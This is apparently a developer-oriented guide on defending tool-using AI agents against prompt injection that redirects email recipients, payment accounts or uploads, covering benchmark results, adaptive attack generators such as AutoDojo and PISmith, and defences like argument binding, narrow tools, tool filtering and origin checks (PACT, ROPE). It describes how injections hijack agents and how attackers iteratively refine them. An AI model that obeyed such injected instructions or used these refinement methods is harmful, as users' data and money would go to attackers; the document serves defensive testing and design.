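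These models are small or old, and GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024. Newer commercial models resist the standard attack much better. In the AgentDyn tests, the rate without defences was 20.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 0.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all of these tests use the same publicly available attack text, and Li, Wen and colleagues think that many newer models have probably seen it in training. A model that has learned to recognise this text may still follow a different one.

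### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can try an injection, see whether it works and revise it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. The program starts with known attacks and keeps a ranked list of the best attempts. In each round, a language model reads the list, suggests why some attempts failed, and writes a new injection. The program plants the new text, runs the agent on the user tasks that involve reading it, and counts how many runs achieve the attacker's goal. After six rounds, it keeps the best injection the model has written.

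The simulated attacker does not know the agent's internal workings or which defence it uses, and learns only how often an injection succeeds. This is realistic for theft, because a thief can count the payments that reach his account.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to write injections through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when an attempt succeeds. Nearly all early attempts fail against a strong defence, so the model has little to learn from and tends to settle on a few phrasings. When successes are rare, *PISmith* therefore encourages varied attempts and gives each success more weight in training.

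The table compares the standard attack with adaptive ones. "Filter" means a separate program that looks for injections in what the agent reads.

| Agent | Source | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter | Ma, Li and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the DataFilter filter | Ma, Li and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yin and colleagues | 23% | 62% |
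| GPT-5-nano | Yin and colleagues | 1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Zhang and colleagues | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Li, Wen and colleagues | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Li, Wen and colleagues | 0.9% | 3.0% |

PIGuard's results are the clearest warning against testing only with the standard attack. It got a perfect score on that test, but six rounds of rewriting were enough for the attack to get through in more than a quarter of runs. The results in the last two rows are more encouraging, but the researchers wrote those adaptive attacks by hand, and they say that attack research lags behind work on defences.

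The GPT-5-nano result supports this. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacking model on a wider range of tasks, its success rate rose from 24% to 52% per attempt, and it reached 75% with ten attempts at each pair. The agent was the same, so the lower figure partly reflected the attacker's limited training. The training included AgentDojo's Workspace suite, which also supplies many of the test pairs, so an agent completely unfamiliar to the attacker might resist more of the attacks. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is also approximate, because they used 168 cases for the fixed attacks and 1,187 for an attacker that could revise its injections during a run.

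An attack success rate also depends on how much effort the attacker is allowed. Ma, Li and colleagues gave their own method and four earlier ones, including PISmith, the same small number of trial runs. Against undefended GPT-4o-mini, their method succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of the other four.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on how the user words the request. Ma, Li and colleagues found that undefended GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of these runs, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests. Filters have particular trouble with to-do lists because an attacker's request can look like one more item, with nothing to mark it as an instruction to the agent.

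### What the system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that about one in 476 automated injections succeeded, far below the undefended rates above.

Recent Claude models also do well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. The same article reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Citing the Fable 5 card, the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

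The same model can have very different rates of successful prompt injection in different products. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The coding result is therefore of little use to a developer building an agent that clicks through web pages.

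The companies' figures are not directly comparable because each test uses different scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts. They also measure prompt injection in general, not how often an attacker could change the recipient of an email in a particular product. They can help a developer choose a model, but the finished agent still needs its own test.

### How many runs are enough

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of a successful attack and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest true rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

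*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This formula gives an upper limit of 2.8% for 105 runs and 0.1% for 2,847 runs. Lim and colleagues report both limits for their own defence, against which the standard attack had no in-scope successes. The 105 runs cover one model on the Slack suite, and the 2,847 runs cover all 949 pairs on three models. By the same formula, zero successes in 129 browser scenarios would allow a true rate of up to 2.3%, if each scenario counted as one independent run. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the limit.

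The runs in these benchmarks are not independent. The 105 Slack runs combine 21 user tasks with only five attacker goals, so a weakness that none of those goals exposes could go unnoticed however often the tester repeats the runs. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack tested, so thousands of failed attempts with one well-known attack text do not limit the success rate of a new one.

As with GPT-6 Astra, a low rate still adds up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

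1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. On average, five attempts would succeed, and a single redirected payment may be worth the trouble.

Here too, real attempts may not be independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have produced a 79% breach rate on Claude Opus 4.6 by the eighth attempt, but in the test that VentureBeat describes, reaching that rate took about 200 attempts. Attacks probably failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. So repeated attacks on one well-protected task may achieve less than the formula predicts. Even without independence, though, 1,000 attempts would still average five successes, and an attacker who writes to many different users will reach some of the less protected cases.

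### Testing before and after a change

A developer can test a real agent by copying the benchmarks' design. The user tasks should resemble actual requests, including some that take a recipient from an email or an account number from a bill. The attacker goals can come from the inventory, with at least one for each destination argument. Some goals should replace the intended destination, others should add a recipient, and others should require a call that the user never requested. The developer should control the accounts used as test destinations. For the email, calendar and file agent in the previous section, combining 30 user tasks with one goal for each of the ten destination arguments would make 300 pairs. If no attack succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%, subject to the same caution about independence.

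The developer tests the old version of the agent first, because if attacks almost never succeed against it, the developer cannot tell from the test whether a change improved anything. Ma, Li and colleagues had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of runs without a defence, so every defence they added appeared nearly perfect. When this happens, the developer needs a stronger attack, or at least a check that the agent can carry out the attacker's goals when a user requests them.

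The test of the new version should use the same pairs, model, settings and attack texts, so that the change being tested is the only difference. The results should list successes separately for each destination argument, because an overall drop from 10% to 2% might mean that the change fixed the email tool completely and left the payment tool as exposed as before.

The developer should then test the new version against an adaptive attacker. Reusing injections that a program optimised against a different defence is a weaker test, because they aren't adapted to the new one. When both versions face several attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest counting a pair of user task and injection task as broken if any attack succeeds. This is closer to real conditions, since an attacker needs only one attack that works.

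Small differences in utility may be noise. When Lim and colleagues repeated their tests with identical settings, the share of tasks completed in a suite varied with a standard deviation of up to 4.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's benign utility on the banking suite was 56.2% without their defence and 50.0% with it, a difference of one task out of 16. Before blaming a defence for a loss of that size, a developer should repeat the runs and read the transcript of the failed task.

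## Removing the destination from what the model can set

Suppose an agent reads an employee's emails and files each week and sends a summary to the employee's manager. The manager's address is in the company's staff directory, so ordinary code can look it up. If the mail tool has no recipient field, the model can't use it to send the summary to anyone else, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so.

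### Why injected text cannot change the recipient

Call the user's request *u*, and call the text that an attacker has placed in the agent's reading *a*. With an ordinary mail tool, the model writes the recipient after reading both:

recipient = model(*u*, *a*)

A different *a* can produce a different recipient. Now let code compute the recipient from trusted state *s*, meaning data that outsiders cannot write, such as the login session, the application's settings and the staff directory:

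recipient = lookup(*s*)

In a technique called binding, ordinary program code sets the recipient argument, and the model neither sees nor supplies it. The attacker's text is not an input to that code, so it cannot change the recipient, even if the model follows every injected instruction it reads.

The lookup must not use anything the model writes. For example, if a function returns an employee's manager and the model supplies the employee's name, an injection could make the model supply a different name. The function has to take the employee's identity from the login session instead.

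Training and instructions leave the first formula in place but make the model less likely to return the attacker's address. They can make this very unlikely, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show, but the address remains a possible output. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes training and careful prompting as heuristic defences, which give some protection but no guarantee. It compares the problem to image recognition, where researchers have worked for over a decade on inputs designed to fool a model without finding a solution.

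### What else has to be true

A fixed recipient protects the user's data only under three premises:

- The trusted state is trustworthy. Anyone who can edit the manager's entry in the directory can redirect every report without injecting anything.
- No other tool reaches the same effect. An agent that can't choose an email recipient can still leak data if it can upload a file to any server.
- The server, meaning the program that carries out the tool call, enforces the limit. Leaving a field out of the schema only changes what the model reads.

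The inventory helps with the second premise. The email, calendar and file agent has ten destination arguments, and fixing the three in its mail tool leaves seven. But an inventory based on schemas can miss effects that a tool's description omits. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file, whose code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service.

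Two tools can also have an effect together that neither has alone. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, which the agent publishes with the project. The researchers observed this leak with Claude 4.5 Haiku, and it requires no attacker. They propose software that analyses a tool's code and lists what the tool can do to files and networks. Developers may not have the code for other people's remote tools, which is a good reason to give an agent few of them.

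### Deleting a tool or hiding it from the model

Deleting the tool is the strongest option. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any, and if the server has no sending function, an injection can't make the agent call one. The developer should also remove the matching permission from the agent's credentials, in case another tool can use it.

A milder option is to keep the tool for the user and hide it from the model. The agent writes a draft, and the user picks the recipient and presses a send button. MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, supports this. It lets a server supply an interactive page with a tool, and the chat application, called the host, displays the page in a sandboxed frame. If a tool's visibility is set to "app", the page may call it but the host should not offer it to the model. According to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*,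 tools are visible to both the page and the model by default, so a developer who forgets the setting exposes the tool to the model.

The project's documentation presents the setting as a convenience for interfaces. The overview recommends it for refresh buttons, page controls and form submissions that would otherwise clutter the agent's context. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* gives the example of a tool that changes an item's quantity in a shopping cart. Neither page presents the setting as a defence against prompt injection.

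According to *MCP Apps*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for Python developers, the server lists app-only tools along with all the others and leaves the filtering to the host. A host that ignored the visibility setting would therefore show the model every tool. The setting is easy to mistake for an access rule because the protocol's reference for C# developers, *Class McpUiToolVisibility*, says its values specify who "can invoke a tool".

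A host that hides a tool from the model may still run it. The model can write the name of a tool it wasn't offered, for instance because the name appears in an injection. If the program that carries out the model's requests looks up that name among all the server's tools, the hidden tool runs. To prevent this, the program has to search only the tools it offered and refuse any other name.

In the sample code from *MCP Apps*, a guide for the AI SDK toolkit for building AI applications, the host splits the server's tools by visibility and gives the model only the tools visible to it. Calls from the interactive page arrive by a separate route, which refuses any tool that isn't visible to the page. The guide also advises developers to treat the page as untrusted and validate every request from it.

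The host performs all of these checks. When a user presses a button, the host forwards the page's request to the MCP server as an ordinary tool call, so the server may be unable to tell it from a call the model wrote. If a tool sends data or money, the developer can move it to a separate server that the agent has no credentials for. Alternatively, the MCP server can require a one-time code that the application issues only after the user clicks.

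The form's recipient field should start empty or take its value from the user's address book. The host passes a tool's arguments and results to the page, so the page could otherwise open with a recipient that the model supplied. A user who pressed "send" without reading it would then approve the attacker's address.

### Binding an argument to the signed-in user

Many arguments depend only on who is using the agent, and the login session already contains that information. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) shows the change in code for an assistant that searches a user's bank transactions. In the first version, the model fills in the user's ID, a start date, an end date and a search term. The application includes the correct ID in the prompt and relies on the model to copy it, so text that mentions a different ID can lead the model to request another customer's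 transactions.

The second version removes the ID from the fields the model fills in. The search function now takes the model's three values and the application's user information as separate inputs and builds the request from both. The ID in this example selects whose data the tool reads rather than where data is sent, but the same change works for a destination, such as a recipient or an account to be credited.

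The damage the first version allows depends on the assistant's credentials. If the assistant contacts the bank's systems with the user's delegated identity, those systems can block access to other customers' records. If it uses one identity for all customers, an attacker could go through the IDs and collect everyone's data. Microsoft therefore recommends delegated identity as well as the code change. Delegated identity offers much less protection when the model sets an email's recipient, because the user is allowed to write to strangers.

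Agent frameworks provide binding in different places. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* explains how developers using that popular framework can mark an argument, such as a user ID, as "injected". This means that the application supplies the argument, and the term is unrelated to prompt injection. The tool's full schema still lists the user ID, but the schema sent to the model leaves it out. After the model writes its call, the application's code sets the user ID in that call and runs the tool.

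In LangChain's example, the assignment replaces any user ID already in the call. This matters because the full schema would accept one from the model. If the code instead filled in the ID only when it was missing, a model that had read an injection could add one, and the code would keep it.

Google's MCP Toolbox, an open-source MCP server for databases, lets developers bind a tool's parameters to set values, either on the server or in the application that connects to it. According to Google's *Core*, a developer can bind a parameter in the application before passing the tool to the model, which then can't see or change it. The value can be a constant or the result of a function that runs at every call, so a developer could use a directory lookup to set the recipient.

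This kind of binding is convenient because it requires no change to the server's configuration, but the server will still accept other values from a program that connects without the binding. The limit holds if the agent can reach the server only through the developer's code, but an agent that also has a shell with network access to the server can bypass it by connecting directly.

With authenticated parameters, the server enforces the limit. When a user signs in, the login service issues an ID token, a signed record of who the user is. The application attaches the token to each tool call without involving the model. The server then replaces the parameter's value with a field from the token, as Google's *AuthServices* explains. In the example in MCP Toolbox's *Generic OIDC Auth*, a database query returns only the rows that belong to a particular user ID, which the server takes from the token.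 The server checks the token's signature, its expiry date and whether the login service issued it for this application. In this configuration, it also rejects any call without a valid token.

Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, a guide for another framework, also takes a second value, the tenant, from the token. The tenant identifies the customer organisation the user belongs to. This suits a service that keeps many companies' records in one database, because a query for one company can't reach another's records.

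A token identifies the user but usually not their manager or the supplier they want to pay. The server has to use the user's ID to look up those values in a protected record.

### Narrow tools and choices from a list

When the destination varies a little from task to task, a developer can replace a general tool with a narrow one. A shop's agent might have a tool that pays any amount to any account. If the agent only pays refunds, the developer can give it `refund_order(order)` instead, which returns the price of an order to the card used to pay for it. An injection could still make the agent refund the wrong order, but it couldn't send the money to a new account.

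How much this helps depends on which destinations the narrow tool can still reach. `reply_to_sender(body)` is more restricted than a general mail tool, but it can still send data to an attacker who emails the user, because it takes the recipient's address from an untrusted incoming email. A tool that can email only addresses at the user's own company excludes outsiders, but at a large firm it still allows thousands of possible recipients.

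A short list is the weakest option because the model still chooses the destination. The application might show the model 12 colleagues, each with a name and an identifier such as "r7". The model returns an identifier, and code finds the matching address. An attacker's address has no identifier, so the model can't select it, but an injection can still cause the model to pick the wrong colleague. The identifiers don't need to be secret as long as the server refuses any that aren't on the list.

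Many model providers can restrict an argument to a fixed set of values. This prevents the model from supplying an invalid value, but the developer should still keep the check in the server, which may receive calls by other routes.

In *CapLite*, by Xu and colleagues, the model makes this kind of choice when a tool call needs a value that the agent has to look up. Code extracts up to 32 candidates from what the agent has read, and the model picks a candidate's identifier or answers "none" or "ask". The model never writes the value itself. For arguments that determine whom or what an action affects, code removes every candidate that the user's request doesn't state before the model chooses.

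In their tests, the protection came from checking values against a trusted source, and making the model choose from a list added none. The researchers first removed the component that compares each value with the user's request, which also removed the filter on the candidates. The model still had to choose from a list, but the list could now include values from an attacker's text. Across eight models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, compared with none before the change. When the researchers instead kept the component and let the model write values freely, no attack succeeded, though the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. A list of colleagues should therefore come from the staff directory and never from names found in the mailbox.

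### From `send_email` to `submit_report`

The weekly report shows the whole change. The agent starts with a general mail tool:

```
name:         send_email
description:  Send an email from the user's account.
arguments:    to (list of text)     The addresses to send to.
              cc (list of text)     The addresses to copy in.
              subject (text)        The subject line.
              body (text)           The message.
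              attachment (file)     A file to attach.
```

The model sets all five arguments after reading a week of other people's emails, so an injection can change any of them. The new tool has one argument:

```
name:         submit_report
description:  Submit the user's weekly report.
arguments:    body (text)           The text of the report.
```

The description doesn't mention an address because the model has no use for one. The server runs the following code when a call arrives:

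```
def submit_report(arguments, session):
    if set(arguments) != {"body"}:
        refuse("submit_report accepts a body and nothing else")

    manager = staff_directory.manager_of(session.user_id)
    if manager is None:
        refuse("no manager on record")

    mail.send(
        sender      = session.user_address,
        to          = [manager.address],
        cc          = [],
        bcc         = [],
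        subject     = "Weekly report",
        body        = arguments["body"],
        attachments = [],
    )
```

`arguments` contains what the model wrote, and `session` comes from the user's login. The first check refuses the call if the model has added a field, such as `to` or `bcc`. The code below it would ignore such a field, but a refusal leaves a record that something tried to set a recipient, which is a useful sign of an attack. The check also protects the user if a developer later changes the function to pass all the arguments to the mail system.

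The code then uses the user's ID to look up their manager in the directory. If no manager is listed, the function stops. It must not take an address from the model instead, because that would bring back the field the developer removed.

Finally, the code sends the message with a fixed subject and empty CC, BCC and attachment lists. It has to pass the recipient and the body to the mail library as separate values. If it pasted everything into one block of text, a line break in the model's text might let the model add another recipient.

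The developer must also remove `send_email` from the agent, or the model can use it instead. The user can still write other messages in an ordinary mail program.

The table shows how many choices of recipient an injection could cause under each design. The free-text count covers only addresses at a single domain with eight lower-case letters before the @ sign, so the real number is far larger.

| Design | What the model supplies | Possible choices of recipient | Can the attacker receive the report? |
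|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Any address | More than 208 billion | Yes |
| List of 12 names, one recipient | One identifier | 12 | Only if the attacker is on the list |
| List of 12 names, any combination | One or more identifiers | 4,095 | Only if the attacker is on the list |
| `submit_report` | Nothing | 1 | Only if the directory entry is wrong |

The last column matters more than the count. A list of 12 trusted colleagues protects the report better than a list of two that includes a former contractor. But a long list goes out of date more easily, because somebody has to remove people who leave.

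A developer can test the new tool without a model by sending the server a call with an extra `to` field and confirming that the server refuses the call. This is one ordinary software test, and it gives the same result every time. When a model chooses the recipient, failed attacks only put an upper limit on the true success rate. The developer should still run the attacks from the inventory against the whole agent, because they may reveal another tool that can produce the same effect.

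The injection can still influence the body of the report. It may add false statements or cause the agent to submit the report at the wrong time, and in either case the report will reach the manager.

### What happened when researchers took tools away

The closest published test of removal is AgentDojo's tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model chooses the tools it will need for the user's request, so an attacker's text can't influence the choice. The program then withholds the other tools. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the model might keep only the tool for reading mail, and the agent would have no payment tool if a planted instruction told it to send money.

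When Debenedetti and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-4o in 2024, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the full attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o 47.7% of the time. The filter worked well because many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker's goals require changing or sending something.

The filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. If all the remaining successes came from those cases, the attack worked in about 44% of them, close to the rate without any defence. The paper doesn't report this breakdown, but the estimate is consistent with the filter giving no protection once the necessary tools were available.

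Xu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also tested AgentDojo's other built-in defences. Two of these depend on the model responding as intended. One, spotlighting, marks text from outside sources, and the other repeats the user's request after each tool call. A separate detector checks tool outputs for injections.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 7,432 | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
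|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,258 | 47.2% | 37.4% |
| Spotlighting | 1,229 | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 969 | 47.6% | 40.3% |
| Tool filter | 226 | 32.7% | 31.2% |
| Injection detector | 224 | 26.7% | 19.5% |

Withholding tools with the tool filter prevented 82% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while marking outside text prevented about 2%. The detector did as well as the tool filter on security, but agents completed fewer tasks with the detector. An attacker could also keep rewriting an injection until the detector missed it, but could not restore a withheld tool that way.

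With the filter, these models completed almost a third fewer tasks when there was no attack, probably because they left out tools that they later needed. This is hard to avoid in tasks where the agent learns what to do next only from the result of an earlier call. But the filter also cut the average run from 32,500 tokens to 11,100.

Debenedetti and colleagues point out another weakness, which AgentDojo doesn't test. If the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an injection read during the first could tell the agent to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. A permanent change such as `submit_report` doesn't have this problem, because the recipient is fixed in every task.

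These experiments remove whole tools, which the model chooses, and don't measure the effect of replacing a recipient field with a fixed value. The case for using a fixed value rests on the argument from inputs and on testing the server. The benchmark results mainly show how much useful work an agent can lose when it has fewer tools.

### Letting the model choose an action but never see the result

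With binding, the model can still read hostile text but can't set the destination. The action-selector pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, prevents the model from reading that text at all. The model reads the user's request and translates it into one or more actions from a list that the developer wrote in advance. Code then runs those actions without returning their results to the model.

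One example is a customer service chatbot with three actions. It can retrieve a link to the customer's last order, send the customer to the settings page to change their password, or send them there to change their payment details. A malicious product review can't affect which action the model chooses, because the model never reads reviews. An action can also be a template with blanks, such as a fixed database query in which the model fills in a date. Even if one of the blanks sets a destination, the model fills it in from the user's request alone. The remaining danger is that a user might paste an attacker's text into that request.

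The pattern suits few applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it in two of their ten case studies. One is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. A fixed set of commands makes it immune to injections in those files, but the developer has to anticipate every useful command, and the assistant mostly loses its ability to search by meaning. To find "all tax-related PDFs", for example, it would need to read the PDFs.

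In the other example, the application behind a furniture shop's chatbot compares each message with a list of requests that the developer considers safe. If one is similar enough, the application carries out that request. An attacker might manipulate the comparison, but the result would still be an action on the list. Customers get no help with requests that the developer didn't think to include.

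The pattern wouldn't work for the weekly report, because the model has to read the week's emails to write it. For that task, the developer needs to set the recipient instead of letting the model choose it.

### Tasks that removal makes impossible

Removing the destination works only when the developer knows it, or has it in a trusted record, before the agent starts reading. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must invite someone called Dora to Slack using the email address on her website. A fixed address can't complete that task, and a list helps only if Dora is already on it. For the same reason, the agent couldn't pay a new supplier using the account number on its first bill.

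The results for *CapLite* give a rough idea of how common this is. Its rule is less strict than a fixed destination because it accepts any recipient, amount or object that appears in the user's request. If the value appears only in something the agent has read, CapLite stops and asks the user. In tests without attacks on 15 models, Xu and colleagues counted 123 of 1,455 runs, or about 8%, that failed after such a question, which went unanswered in the benchmark. In one case where a simulated user answered, the agent completed the task after a single confirmation. A fixed destination would rule out more tasks, since it also excludes addresses that the user types.

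Users may not tolerate this restriction. Adam and colleagues expect people to quickly switch off blanket restrictions that get in the way of their work. If an employee responds to `submit_report` by reconnecting the general mail tool, the agent is as exposed as before. A developer can reduce this risk by checking which destinations people use before removing any.

For the email, calendar and file agent, most of the ten destination arguments can change without much inconvenience:

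| Destination argument | Change | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| `upload_file`: server, api_key | Bind both to the application's settings | Uploads to other services |
| `save_file`: folder | Bind to a private default folder | Choosing a folder in the request |
| `share_file`: access level | Bind to "named people" | Links that anyone can open |
| `share_file`: person | Choose from a list of colleagues | Sharing with outsiders |
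| `create_event`: attendees | Choose from a list of colleagues | Inviting outsiders |
| `send_email`: to, cc, bcc | Replace the tool with `submit_report` | All other email sent by the agent |
| `open_page`: url | Delete the tool | Reading web pages |

The last two changes limit the agent's usefulness the most. If users rely on the agent for ordinary correspondence, `submit_report` is too narrow and the developer will have to keep a recipient argument. Code should then check where each address came from before the message goes out. Taking the web address out of the model's control is harder still, because an agent doing research has to visit pages that nobody could have listed in advance.

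## Checking where a destination value came from

Some requests leave the agent to find the destination. A user who says "reply to her" expects it to take the address from an email, and a user who says "pay this bill" expects it to take the account number from the bill. The developer can't bind either value in advance, so the model has to supply it after reading text that an outsider may have written. Before the tool runs, ordinary code can often establish where the value came from, even though it can't tell a good address from a bad one by appearance.

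Three research teams published checks of this kind in 2026. The designs differ in who decides which origins are acceptable and in how much they trust a record's fields, such as an email's sender.

### Why a check on the whole call fails

The simplest origin check blocks an entire tool call if outside text influenced any part of it. Fan and colleagues prove that this can't work for ordinary email. Their proof compares two runs in which an agent reads a web page and sends an email about it.

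| Run | Recipient comes from | Body comes from | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | User's request | Web page | Allow |
| Hijacked | Web page | Web page | Block |

1. A whole-call check gives the mail tool a single label, either sensitive or not sensitive.
2. If the label is "sensitive", the check blocks any call that contains outside text. The body of the honest email comes from a web page, so the check blocks the honest email.
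3. If the label is "not sensitive", the check lets outside text into the call, so it also allows the hijacked email.
4. There is no other label to try, so the check gets one of the two runs wrong.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the two runs differ only in the origin of one argument. The proof doesn't apply to a check that examines the recipient separately, because that is no longer a whole-call check. It also doesn't apply to a filter that tries to recognise malicious wording, because the proof covers only decisions based on origin.

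### A minimum trust level for each argument

PACT, the system that Fan and colleagues published in May 2026, checks each argument separately. It uses four trust levels. From highest to lowest, they are trusted settings, the user's request, structured results from internal tools, and outside text such as web pages, emails and files. The minimum level depends on the argument's role, so a recipient needs at least the level of the user's request. The call goes ahead only if, for every argument,

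trust(value) ≥ minimum(role)

When the agent builds a value from two parts, the result takes the lower of their levels:

trust(*a* combined with *b*) = min(trust(*a*), trust(*b*))

Suppose the user asks the agent to write to Anna, and the agent joins "anna@" to a company domain it found on a web page. Because the domain came from outside text, PACT treats the whole address as outside text and blocks the email, even though the name came from the user.

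PACT also keeps a list of every source that contributed to a value. Without this list, an attacker's address could gain trust by passing through another tool. For example, if an agent ran a web page through a reformatting tool, the output would count as a structured internal result. In controlled tests, PACT stopped 100% of attacks with the list and 80% without it.

Finding the origin is the difficult part, because the model writes every argument as plain text with no label. PACT first looks for an exact match in the user's words and the trusted settings, then in the results of earlier tool calls. If it recognises a simple transformation of known values, it combines their levels. It gives a low level to a target whose origin remains unclear, and for less sensitive arguments a language model may classify the origin. On 20 real MCP tools, this process found the correct origin 77.4% of the time.

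When Fan and colleagues gave PACT the correct origins in 17 test scenarios, it allowed all nine honest calls and blocked all eight attacks. In AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer the origins itself, it cost the agents some of their tasks. These are the results for the three models that the team describes as strongest:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks stopped, no defence | Attacks stopped, PACT |
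|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The 100% security score is weaker evidence than it looks. Without a defence, only one to three attacks succeeded on these models, so PACT had little to stop. Assuming independent runs, zero successes in 27 attempts is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 10.5%. For two other Qwen models, the paper reports 96.3% security in its text but 100% in its table.

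By default, PACT would refuse both "reply to her" and "pay this bill" because it classes emails and files as outside text, which can't set a recipient or an account. A developer can make an exception by writing a trusted procedure, such as a lookup in a list of approved suppliers, that certifies a value for one role only. In the week-long trial, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, but the trial was too small to show how well it would suit users who often let the agent choose the recipient.

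### Choosing the rules from the user's request

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, can apply different rules to different requests. It recognises three trusted origins for a destination:

- The user's request, together with the user's own identity on the platform, such as their email address.
- A source that the user named and whose identity the platform has verified, such as an authenticated email from a colleague mentioned in the request.
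- The user's own protected records, such as the platform's log of past orders or payments.

The platform doesn't trust a file or web page unless it can trace all of the content to a verified author. This applies even when the user names the file, because an attacker may have written part of it.

The developer first needs a table of sensitive arguments, with a default rule for each. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write these tables, reviewed them, and kept them fixed throughout the tests. For email recipients and payment accounts, the default accepts values from the request or from a named source. Each task then has three steps:

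1. A language model called the router reads the request, the table and trusted account facts such as the user's contacts. It lists the sources that the user named, and it can change a default rule, for example to accept an account from past payments. The router never reads emails, web pages or other tool results, so an injection in them can't affect the policy.
2. The agent works normally. Separate code labels everything the agent reads, using the tool that returned it and the identity that the platform attached to it. The code ignores any claim that the text makes about its own author.
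3. Before each call that sends or changes something, code looks for every sensitive value in the texts that the policy accepts. If one value is missing from them, the call doesn't run.

The code requires a match on the complete value. A trusted email that contains joann@example.com doesn't authorise ann@example.com, even though the shorter address appears inside the longer one. Each item in a list must pass the check separately, so an injection can't add an attacker's address to a list of legitimate recipients. The CC and BCC fields get the same check.

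In one AgentDyn task, Lily has emailed the user a link to a shared document, and the user asks the agent to download it, summarise it and send the summary back to her. The router lists Lily as a named source. When the agent calls the mail tool, the code finds the recipient in Lily's authenticated email and allows the call. DRIFT, a defence that derives its expected values from the request alone, filled in a guessed address for Lily, and the agent sent the summary there.

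Ma and colleagues prove that these origin rules always reject an argument value that appears only in text an attacker could write, and that rewording the text can't change the decision about a given value. Both results assume that the platform's labels are accurate and the table is complete. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent chose the right value among the accepted ones, so an injection might still make it write to the wrong colleague.

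### What the router adds

ROPE almost eliminated successful attacks on AgentDyn, but the agents completed fewer tasks:

| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

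For GPT-4o-mini, the difference is six of the 60 tasks. DRIFT, the closest competitor in these tests, completed 18.3% of the tasks with the same model, and 3.2% of attacks succeeded against it. Attacks that AutoDojo's program rewrote specifically to defeat ROPE did hardly any better than the standard text.

Only seven attacks succeeded against ROPE on AgentDyn across all four models, and they exploited requests that left a sensitive value entirely to outside text. The correct value and the attacker's value had the same origin, so an origin check couldn't separate them. When ROPE does enforce a rule in this situation, it refuses both values. Ma and colleagues examined 411 runs without an attack for failures across both benchmarks, and found that ROPE had refused a value in 96 of them. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an outsider could have written.

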